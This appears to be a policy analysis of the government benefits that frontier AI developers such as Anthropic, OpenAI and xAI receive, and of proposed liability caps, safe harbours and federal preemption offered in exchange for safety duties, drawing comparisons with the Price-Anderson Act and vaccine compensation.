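Anthropic's defence contract was worth at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.21% of the company's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which had reached $47 billion by late May 2026, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*.

The share was larger when Anthropic signed, because its revenue was lower. Revenue was $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

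| Period | Anthropic's revenue, at an annual rate | Contract's largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 4.3% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.21% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $67.2 billion | 0.15% |

The two rows for 2026 are hypothetical because the Pentagon had already ended its contracts with Anthropic in a dispute over how it could use the company's models.

Revenue also overstates what a contract is worth to a company, because the company has to spend money to do the work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $974 million in operating income on $11.56 billion of revenue, a margin of 8.4 percent. At that margin, a contract paying $100 million a year would yield $8.4 million in annual operating income.

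Some of the value of government work doesn't appear in these figures. A company needs a security clearance to handle classified material, and it can't apply for one without a sponsor, such as a government agency. A developer that already has cleared staff and approved systems is better placed to win the next contract than a newcomer with an equally good model.

Other customers may also follow the government's lead. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If customers who supply 1 percent of its revenue left, Anthropic would lose $672 million a year at its third-quarter rate, nearly seven times the contract's annual ceiling. Losing a few large buyers could do much more damage, since five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first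 nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*). If one of them does a lot of federal work, it may not want to be seen using a supplier that the Pentagon distrusts.

So the government has far more leverage over Anthropic than you would infer from the 0.2 percent. But that leverage doesn't put Anthropic in the government's debt. Under reciprocity, a company owes a return only on what it gained, and it gains nothing from the government's ability to cost it $672 million by criticising it.

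### Access to national laboratories

In November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order and directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The laboratories get advanced models, and Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to some of its research tools. The developers get difficult problems to test their models on and experts who can tell them where the answers are wrong. They might also learn from data they couldn't buy, such as decades of experimental results in nuclear physics.

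The agreements have benefited developers, but the value of that benefit is hard to estimate. It depends mostly on which data each developer can see and whether it may use what it learns in commercial products. If a developer could train a product on taxpayer-funded data, the government could fairly ask for cheap access to that product or a share of the revenue. If the developer only lends its model to the laboratory's scientists, the laboratory may owe the developer something instead.

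### Federal land and permits

The Energy Department has listed 16 federal sites where it might invite technology companies to build data centres, according to WTOP News' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). The site furthest along is the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In February 2026 a subsidiary of SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, leased 189 acres there for the first of 17 planned buildings, according to *SB Energy* in the industry directory Baxtel. The campus also covers private farmland next to the plant.

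OpenAI joined the project in August. OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease from SB Energy for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028. OpenAI is therefore renting from a company that is itself a tenant of the government.

Even free land would be a small subsidy for a project of this size. At a rent of $10,000 an acre per year, which is high for rural Ohio, the government would forgo $1.9 million a year by giving away the use of the 189 acres. In return for the lease, SB Energy has agreed to pay for a faster cleanup of the site, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026). It has also promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission infrastructure. The project's most valuable public support may be the $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for gas-fired power stations, which the Trump administration obtained through a trade agreement with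 Japan.

How much of this reaches OpenAI depends on its leases. Baxtel describes them as triple-net, meaning the tenant pays the property tax, insurance and upkeep as well as the rent. A cut in property tax would therefore benefit OpenAI. A low rent on the federal land would benefit SB Energy, unless OpenAI had negotiated a share of the savings.

OpenAI has also promised to put $40 million into a community fund in Ohio, matching an earlier commitment by SB Energy, and to offer about 844,000 students $100 each in credit for its coding tool. The credits have a face value of $84 million, but they will cost OpenAI less if many students never use them, and they also advertise the product. The company has promised annual reports on local hiring and on water and energy use. OpenAI presents these commitments as its own principles and says it will turn them into specific public measures in an agreement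 with the community. Until then, residents may have little they can enforce if they think the company has broken a promise.

No frontier developer is among the partners named so far at two other federal sites. At Paducah, Kentucky, the Energy Department is working with electricity companies and the investment firm Brookfield. At Savannah River, South Carolina, it has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease, according to Nuclear News' *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* (2026). Frontier developers have not received anything at either site yet, though they may rent space there later.

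The government has also offered faster permits. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to speed up reviews of large data centre projects, including those that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Faster permits could be worth more than cheap land. If a building will earn $400 million a year after running costs, opening it three months sooner brings in an extra $100 million in its first year. If agencies save time by hiring more reviewers, taxpayers pay a little, but if they skip the study of a wetland, the people living downstream bear the risk. The Portsmouth campus was still going through federal wetland permitting this autumn.

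### Electricity and state taxes

A utility's other customers can subsidise a data centre without any government spending money. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on a power station and lines that only a new data centre needs. If the utility spreads the cost over all the electricity it sells, and the data centre uses 30 percent of that electricity, other customers pay $350 million.

States are trying to prevent this. In early 2026, 27 of them had bills pending on how to charge very large users (Glosser, 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*). Idaho's statute, due to take effect in July, covers new users above 50 megawatts. Each must have a contract approved by the state's utility commission and pay for any equipment the utility would not otherwise have needed. In the example, the data centre would pay the whole $500 million. The data centre must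 also provide financial security in case it closes early and leaves other customers paying for a power station that is no longer needed.

The White House asked technology companies for a similar commitment in March 2026. SB Energy has agreed to a separate rate structure in Ohio, under which the project pays for its power stations and lines whether or not it uses them. A company that keeps such a promise avoids taking a subsidy from other customers, but it doesn't repay the public for anything else.

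Tax exemptions are often worth much more than federal contracts. More than thirty states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 6 percent, the exemption on $10 billion of servers is worth $600 million. Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of the state's exemption at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, but most of Virginia's data centres belong to cloud companies and landlords.

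A developer that owns its data centre gets the exemption directly. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor announced that xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, would invest more than $20 billion in a data centre in Southaven. The state certified the project for exemptions from sales, income and franchise taxes. Officials usually defend such exemptions by saying the company would otherwise build elsewhere. If so, the state has given up tax it would never have collected. The company still gains when states bid against each other, because it can take the better offer.

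Residents have often been unable to see this bargaining. In November 2026 OpenAI said it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when discussing future sites, according to CNA's *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. The announcement followed elections in which opposition to data centres was a major issue.

### The federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. Under a backstop, the government promises to cover lenders' losses if a borrower can't pay. Within hours Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and said that if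 one developer failed, others would take its place.

OpenAI had proposed in a letter to the White House the month before that a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories be extended to AI data centres. The credit would be worth $3.5 billion on $10 billion of qualifying spending.

OpenAI eventually got a guarantee from a private company, Nvidia, which is backing the Ohio project with $105 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI and Nvidia join forces for new enormous Ohio data center*. Nvidia has its own reason to back the project, since the site will use only its computing equipment. If Nvidia ever has to pay, its shareholders will bear the loss.

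Some critics think that AI developers benefit from an unspoken guarantee because lenders expect the US government to rescue the developers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for cases where a firm has less reason to be careful because a possible bailout limits its losses.

Such an expectation can be worth a lot. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion, and lenders think there is a 10 percent chance each year that it will fail and cost them half their money. They will charge an extra 5 percentage points of interest, or $500 million a year, to cover the expected loss. If they think the government would cover their losses half the time, they will charge only $250 million. The developer saves $250 million a year even though the government has promised it nothing.

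If lenders charge a developer less only because they guess that the government would rescue it, the saving is hard to call a privilege, because the government hasn't granted it. The case is much stronger if officials encouraged the guess, for example by saying that the country can't let a particular developer fail. Critics would also need evidence that lenders charge less because of it. Nvidia's guarantee is some evidence that they don't, since a landlord that trusted the government to rescue OpenAI would have had less need for the guarantee, but lenders may want both.

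A rescue could become more likely as developers sign larger contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic's commitments for computing power and other infrastructure could total $807 billion, about six times its cash and short-term investments in June. Some of the contracts are easy to cancel, but a developer that defaulted on the rest could cause some of its suppliers to fail. Officials with no sympathy for the developer might still rescue it to protect those suppliers.

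If lenders come to rely on the government rescuing AI developers, a duty tied to that benefit would be financial. A government could require developers to hold enough cash to meet their commitments through a bad year, or to plan how they would close without harming hospitals and other customers. Lenders' expectation of a rescue would not by itself justify rules about what a chatbot says.

### Public ownership

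OpenAI has also talked to the White House about giving the government shares. In an April 2026 policy paper, the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households. In June, President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50 percent public stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that week.

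In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, and would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026).

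A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

The $62.5 billion comes to roughly $480 for each of about 130 million American households. Households would get that money only if the fund sold the shares. If the fund kept them, households would have to wait for dividends from OpenAI, which is still making large losses.

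A company that gives shares to the public may gain a privilege as a result, because the government then loses money if the company's value falls. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $6.25 billion. The government would also have a reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic when awarding contracts. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the reason for favouritism but strengthen the reason to avoid regulation, because the government would lose money whenever it slowed down the whole industry.

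The concern extends beyond AI. The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, including the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven of Cato compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but was worried about the legal issues.

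Reciprocity can't explain a gift as large as OpenAI's $62.5 billion, because the developers' known federal benefits are worth only millions of dollars a year, or perhaps hundreds of millions if faster permits work well. The better argument for a public stake is that AI may make a few shareholders extremely rich while other people lose their jobs. That argument would apply equally to a developer that had never dealt with the government.

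### Applying the test

The table applies the test for special duties to each benefit. It leaves out the $1 agency deals and the proposed stakes, because in both the company gives something to the government.

| Benefit | Status | Selective? | Sought by the developer? | Substantial for the developer? | A duty it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | Received; Anthropic's ended | Yes | Yes | Barely, for Anthropic | Making the systems supplied secure and reliable |
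| Access to national laboratories | Received | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Protecting the data and sharing results |
| Federal land in Ohio | Received by SB Energy | Yes | No, SB Energy sought it | Probably not | Cleaning up the site |
| Faster permits | Offered | Partly, since only large projects qualify | Yes | Possibly | Reducing damage to the site's surroundings |
| Cheap electricity at other customers' expense | Depends on the state | Yes, where it exists | Varies | It can be | Paying the full cost of new lines and power stations |
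| State tax exemptions | Received by whoever buys the equipment | Yes | Usually | Yes, if it owns the data centre | Delivering the promised investment, or repaying the tax |
| Federal backstop | Discussed, then disowned | It would be | Disputed | It would be | Holding cash reserves and limiting dividends |

xAI's exemption in Mississippi comes closest to passing the whole test. The state could fairly ask xAI to repay the tax if it abandoned the data centre, or to limit pollution from the turbines that power it. It would have a harder time justifying a demand that xAI test its models for help with biological weapons in return for cheaper servers. A model trained in Southaven is no more dangerous because Mississippi waived the sales tax, and a rival trained in a state without an exemption needs the same test.

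## Protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety duties

Congress has not capped the damages an AI developer can owe. Several legislators have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits, usually in exchange for safety duties. The closest American precedent is a bargain Congress struck with the nuclear industry in 1957.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors, because one disaster could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. That year's Price-Anderson Act made operators buy the available insurance and promised victims another $500 million from the government. The act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, which was 8 percent of the property damage in the study's worst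 case.

Operators now fund the scheme themselves. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays a retrospective premium of up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors in the scheme, these two layers provide roughly $16 billion. If that runs out, Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the remaining victims, but it hasn't said who would pay. In 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

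The retrospective premium gives each company a reason to care how the others run their plants. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

Operators also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews the design of each reactor, tests the people who run it and stations inspectors at the plant. Because reactors are dangerous, the government would license them even if operators faced unlimited liability. In return for the cap specifically, operators must carry the insurance, join the pool and, after a serious accident, give up certain legal defences, so that victims don't have to prove anyone was careless.

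People living near two planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, and a trial judge struck it down because he thought it encouraged carelessness and gave victims too little in return. The Supreme Court reversed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational basis, and he accepted encouraging private companies to build reactors as that basis. He rejected the argument about carelessness because the cap did not weaken licensing and an operator would probably lose its own plant in any large accident. He also thought victims had received a fair substitute for their lawsuits, since they had a guaranteed fund, easier claims and a promise of further help from Congress. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a substitute at all.

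*Duke Power* therefore suggests that Congress could cap AI developers' liability. Whether the cap would be fair or wise would depend on what the public received in return.

In 1986, after lawsuits had driven several vaccine makers out of the market, Congress created a compensation programme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. A family can claim for a recognised injury without proving that the maker was at fault, though the programme limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000. In return, families lost some of their right to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they can't sue a maker for failing to design a safer vaccine.

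The SAFETY Act of 2002 covers products meant to prevent terrorism, such as explosives detectors. A company that wants protection submits its product to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews whether it works and decides how much insurance the company must carry. If the product fails during a terrorist attack, the company owes no more than that amount. The Act is closer to the proposals for AI because the company volunteers for a review and gets protection if it passes, but it provides no fund to pay victims what they can no longer recover from the company.

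### What a cap is worth

Let *L* be the loss in a given year and *C* the cap. The expected loss that the cap leaves uncovered is

*E[max(L − C, 0)]*

The expression is the average amount by which the loss exceeds the cap across all possible outcomes, with the excess counted as zero in years when the loss is below the cap.

Suppose that an AI developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, and that the law caps its liability at $10 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $90 billion, which comes to an average of $90 million a year. That average would be $900 million if the chance were 1 in 100, and $9 million if it were 1 in 10,000. Nobody can yet estimate such a chance for AI with any precision, so a legislature that grants a cap doesn't know how large a subsidy it is providing.

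The cap may be worth less than $90 million to the developer. A developer with only $30 billion in assets could never have paid the full $100 billion, so the cap saves it $20 billion in the bad year, or $20 million a year on average. The table breaks down the annual cost and adds a case in which safety duties halve the chance of the disaster.

| Developer with $30 billion in assets | Expected harm per year | Paid by the developer | Left to victims or taxpayers |
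|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| $10 billion cap | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| $10 billion cap, with duties that halve the chance | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million |

Here the exchange benefits the public, which bears $45 million a year instead of $70 million. The public would break even if the duties cut the chance of disaster by 22 percent. Without a cap, a developer with $200 billion in assets could pay for the whole loss, and the public would bear nothing. But with the cap, the public would bear $45 million a year even if the duties halved the risk. The public might still accept the exchange if the loss consisted mostly of deaths, because most people value a smaller chance of dying more than a larger payment to their heirs.

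So a cap costs the public least when the developer couldn't have paid anyway, and duties make up for that cost only if they reduce the risk. Two common kinds of duty don't reduce it: those that require what the developer already does, such as publishing a safety policy that has been on its website for years, and those that general law would impose regardless of the cap. The table also rests on the assumption that the developer is equally careful with or without the cap. If the cap makes it less careful, the duties have to offset the added risk before they can reduce the risk overall.

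A legislature could instead charge the developer a yearly fee for the cap and put the money in a fund for victims. A fee of $90 million would, on average, cover the losses above the cap. But if the disaster happened after ten years, the fund would hold only $900 million plus interest, while victims would have lost $90 billion more than the developer had to pay. The state would have to lend the fund the difference.

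### Safe harbours for AI developers

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets stated requirements. Proposals for AI safe harbours differ widely in the protection they offer and the requirements they set.

| Proposal | What it protects | What the developer owes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (2025) | Developers whose models make errors when professionals use them for clients | Publish technical details and instructions, and keep them current | The Senate has not voted on it |
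| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Frontier developers, when a model contributes to mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage | Publish safety and transparency reports, and avoid causing the harm intentionally or recklessly | Illinois adopted a different frontier law, SB 315 |
| Dean Ball's plan (2025) | Certified developers, when customers misuse their models | Meet the standards of a licensed private body | A policy proposal |
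| California SB 813, early version | Certified developers, in suits over injury or property damage | Obtain certification from an approved private body | Legislators removed the safe harbour |
| California SB 813, as signed | A court may take an audit into account | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | Signed in September 2026 |

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would cover doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI in their work. If a doctor relied on a model that misread a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The developer would have this protection only if it had published what the bill requires and hadn't acted recklessly or dishonestly. Doctors usually carry insurance, so the patient could still be compensated. The main risk is that doctors would pay for errors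 they can't detect, and published details about a model's failures would help them only if they had time to read them.

SB 3444 would have left victims much worse off. It would have protected developers only from claims over "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer whose model contributed to seriously injuring 99 people would have faced ordinary lawsuits, but one more victim could have protected it. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, the industry pays the first $16 billion and is protected only above that. In the illustration above, SB 3444 amounts to a cap of zero, which would leave victims or taxpayers to bear the full $100 million a year.

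The duties in SB 3444 were also light, since the large developers already published the kinds of documents it required. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois legislators had passed another frontier safety bill by early June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a later federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists that Illinois law, SB 315, alongside California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

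### Private governance

Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating AI companies by how much they spend, set out a more ambitious exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Participation would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people did with its models. The commission could revoke the licence of any organisation it found ignoring violations, and every developer certified by that organisation would lose its protection.

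Government agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier models and are slow to rewrite rules when the technology changes. Under the plan, competing private bodies could do both faster. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the idea, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

Developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them, so a lenient body would attract clients. The threat of revoking a body's licence is meant to prevent this, since a developer that chose a lenient body would risk losing its legal protection. But a commission may find this threat hard to carry out. If one body had certified the three largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, possibly including one that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might well prefer to issue a warning.

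California's SB 813 began as a version of this plan. Its early text would have made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim by showing that an approved body had certified the model. Very little of that protection survived in the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, under the signed law, an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from a model. A jury can therefore hear that a developer passed an audit and still find the developer careless. Defendants can often introduce such evidence anyway, so the clause may not change much.

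The law still creates state-approved auditors, known as independent verification organisations, and the state must publish its criteria for approving them by May 2027. Without a safe harbour, developers need another reason to hire one. Insurers or large customers might require an audit. California might also make audits compulsory. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered officials to study stronger measures, such as placing auditors inside developers' offices.

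The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier and would limit lawsuits against that verifier. If a model the verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules would be immune even from that claim. Trahan's office does not mention the immunity in its summary of the bill.

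One argument for the immunity is that a small auditing firm can't insure against a $100 billion disaster, and might refuse to examine the most dangerous models if it could be held liable for one. But the immunity is hard to reconcile with Fathom's description of verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", because the only serious penalty left is the loss of a licence. The bill does require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it assessed turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That gives verifiers a good reason to write down every problem they find, though the incentive is weaker for a verifier that expects to close soon or earns most of its money from a single developer.

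### Bills that would increase liability

Other legislators want to make developers easier to sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, so an injured person could sue a developer for a defective design or a failure to warn. It would also void contract terms that waive those rights. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a model product-liability bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, one from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy and the other from Trahan, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue developers and operators.

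These bills treat the threat of a lawsuit as a safety measure. A developer knows more about its model than any regulator, and if it has to pay for the harm it causes, it has reason to look for precautions that no statute mentions. A safe harbour removes that reason once the developer has met the listed requirements. A cap on liability can similarly lead the owner of a dangerous plant to skip a worthwhile safety system.

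Lawsuits also have gaps, which are largest for the disasters that worry safety advocates most. The developer with $30 billion in assets leaves $70 million a year uncovered even with no cap. Victims may struggle to show that a model, rather than a determined attacker, caused their injuries. A court case also comes after the accident. For these risks, a developer's fear of being sued can supplement inspection and testing but can't replace them.

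### Preemption as a protection

Federal preemption of state safety rules also protects developers by saving them compliance costs and sparing them stricter rules, though it doesn't directly reduce what they owe accident victims.

The industry mostly talks about compliance costs. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That is probably true of rules on chatbots or age checks, but the argument is weak for frontier safety laws, whose heaviest duties fall on very large companies. If a developer spent $1 million a year on a separate safety report for each of the 50 states, the total would be $50 million, less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualised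 revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Companies of that size would gain far more from avoiding stricter rules than from reducing paperwork.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, so it is not evidence that those laws slow it.

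Congress has rejected preempting state AI laws without imposing federal duties in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The proposals since then have offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

| Proposal | State rules displaced | What developers would owe | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | A published safety plan, outside audits every six months, disclosure of risks before release | Its sponsors split it into separate bills |
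| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Reports, audits and continuous outside verification, depending on size; obedience to emergency orders | In committee since July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's rewrite | Only state rules weaker than the federal ones | The same kinds of duty, with more reporting | Outlined in November; her Republican co-author has not signed on |
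| Senate negotiations | State laws on certain serious risks | A duty to design models so as to prevent catastrophe | Stalled by late September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Testing, safety plans, incident reports and regular outside review | A private draft shared with members of Congress |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it. This limit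 on state laws would have reached well beyond catastrophic risks. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks.

Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written (Bullock 2026, in *Congress Should Do Something*). He considered the protection disproportionate because it covered the building of AI models in general, while the new duties concerned a few dangerous models.

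The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, narrows the exchange. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers, but only in the three areas the bill itself regulates. State laws that apply to everyone would stand, and these seem to include ordinary negligence law, so victims could still sue a developer. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the federal bill's limit on state laws, as introduced, would block the core of Fiefia's bill.

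The duties rise with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its risks when releasing it. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending would have to give a verifier access to its records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

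In November Trahan outlined a version that would make the federal rules a floor, so that states could still go further, and would add rules on disclosing and auditing AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Making the federal rules a floor takes away most of what developers would have gained. If federal law gave a developer fifteen days to report an incident and New York gave it three, the developer would have to meet New York's deadline. The rewritten bill looks like ordinary safety regulation and is hardly an exchange any more, since a legislature can justify such regulation by the danger of the models without offering developers anything.

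In September Reuters reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models, a federal power to block unsafe ones, and preemption of state laws on risks such as help with biological weapons. The talks, led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, so they have little reason to accept terms that they resisted in the minority. But President Trump can still veto a bill, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has objected to anything that might slow the industry.

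Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill with duties much like those in the FRONTIER Act. The biggest difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue the order and the developer contest it afterwards. No other federal agency could suspend a model under Anthropic's draft. The judge could act only against a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

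Anthropic has reason to want protection from the federal government as well as from the states. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department gave it about 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department withdrew the order almost three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to terms that included giving the government access to new models before release.

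A clear procedure would be better for the public too, since hospitals and businesses lost the models without warning. But requiring a judge's approval first would delay action in a real emergency. The FRONTIER Act has a more convincing solution, which lets the Secretary act at once but makes the order expire unless the government can justify it.

### Is the exchange worth making?

Defenders' strongest argument for these exchanges is that they give developers legal certainty. Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI models, so a developer can't know which precautions a jury will think it should have taken. That uncertainty may lead it to hold back a useful medical product while a less scrupulous rival releases one. A statute that defines reasonable care would help, but it doesn't have to cap damages. A legislature can specify the required tests and still make a developer that skips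 them pay full damages.

Supporters of liability protection also argue that it persuades companies to take part. This was true of nuclear power if the trial judge in *Duke Power* was right that companies would probably not have built the two plants without a cap on liability. AI developers are already spending enormous sums on new models without one, so Congress doesn't need a cap to get models built. The argument is stronger where a safety measure is voluntary. A developer that hesitates to let outsiders examine its records might agree if a good audit gave it some help in court, which is roughly what remains of SB 813. But a state that can require the audit by law doesn't need to offer a safe harbour in return.

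Burger's answer to the worry about carelessness is also weaker for AI. He pointed out that a nuclear operator would probably lose its plant in a large accident. If an attacker uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the developer's data centres will be undamaged and its model will still work. The developer would face public anger and perhaps a government shutdown order, but these are less certain than the loss of a reactor. Burger could also point to a licensing system that had been inspecting reactors for years. There is no equivalent for AI models yet, so Congress would be granting the protection before anyone knew how well the inspections worked.

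The proposed duties may also be weaker than they appear in a summary. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. The disaster might kill people who had not shared in the benefits. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster would protect such people better, though that chance would be just as hard for verifiers to measure.

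One national standard makes sense for risks that cross state lines, such as stolen models and engineered viruses. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. But a single standard needs to be adaptable. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The bill's wording would also stop states from requiring even small developers to report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights, although the federal reporting rules would not apply to those developers.

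An expiry date reduces this danger because the holder of the protection has to ask for it again. The Great American AI Act draft would have ended both its audits and its broadest limits on states after three years unless Congress renewed them. That is much shorter than the commitment Congress made to the nuclear industry in 2024, but Fiefia still thought it too long, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

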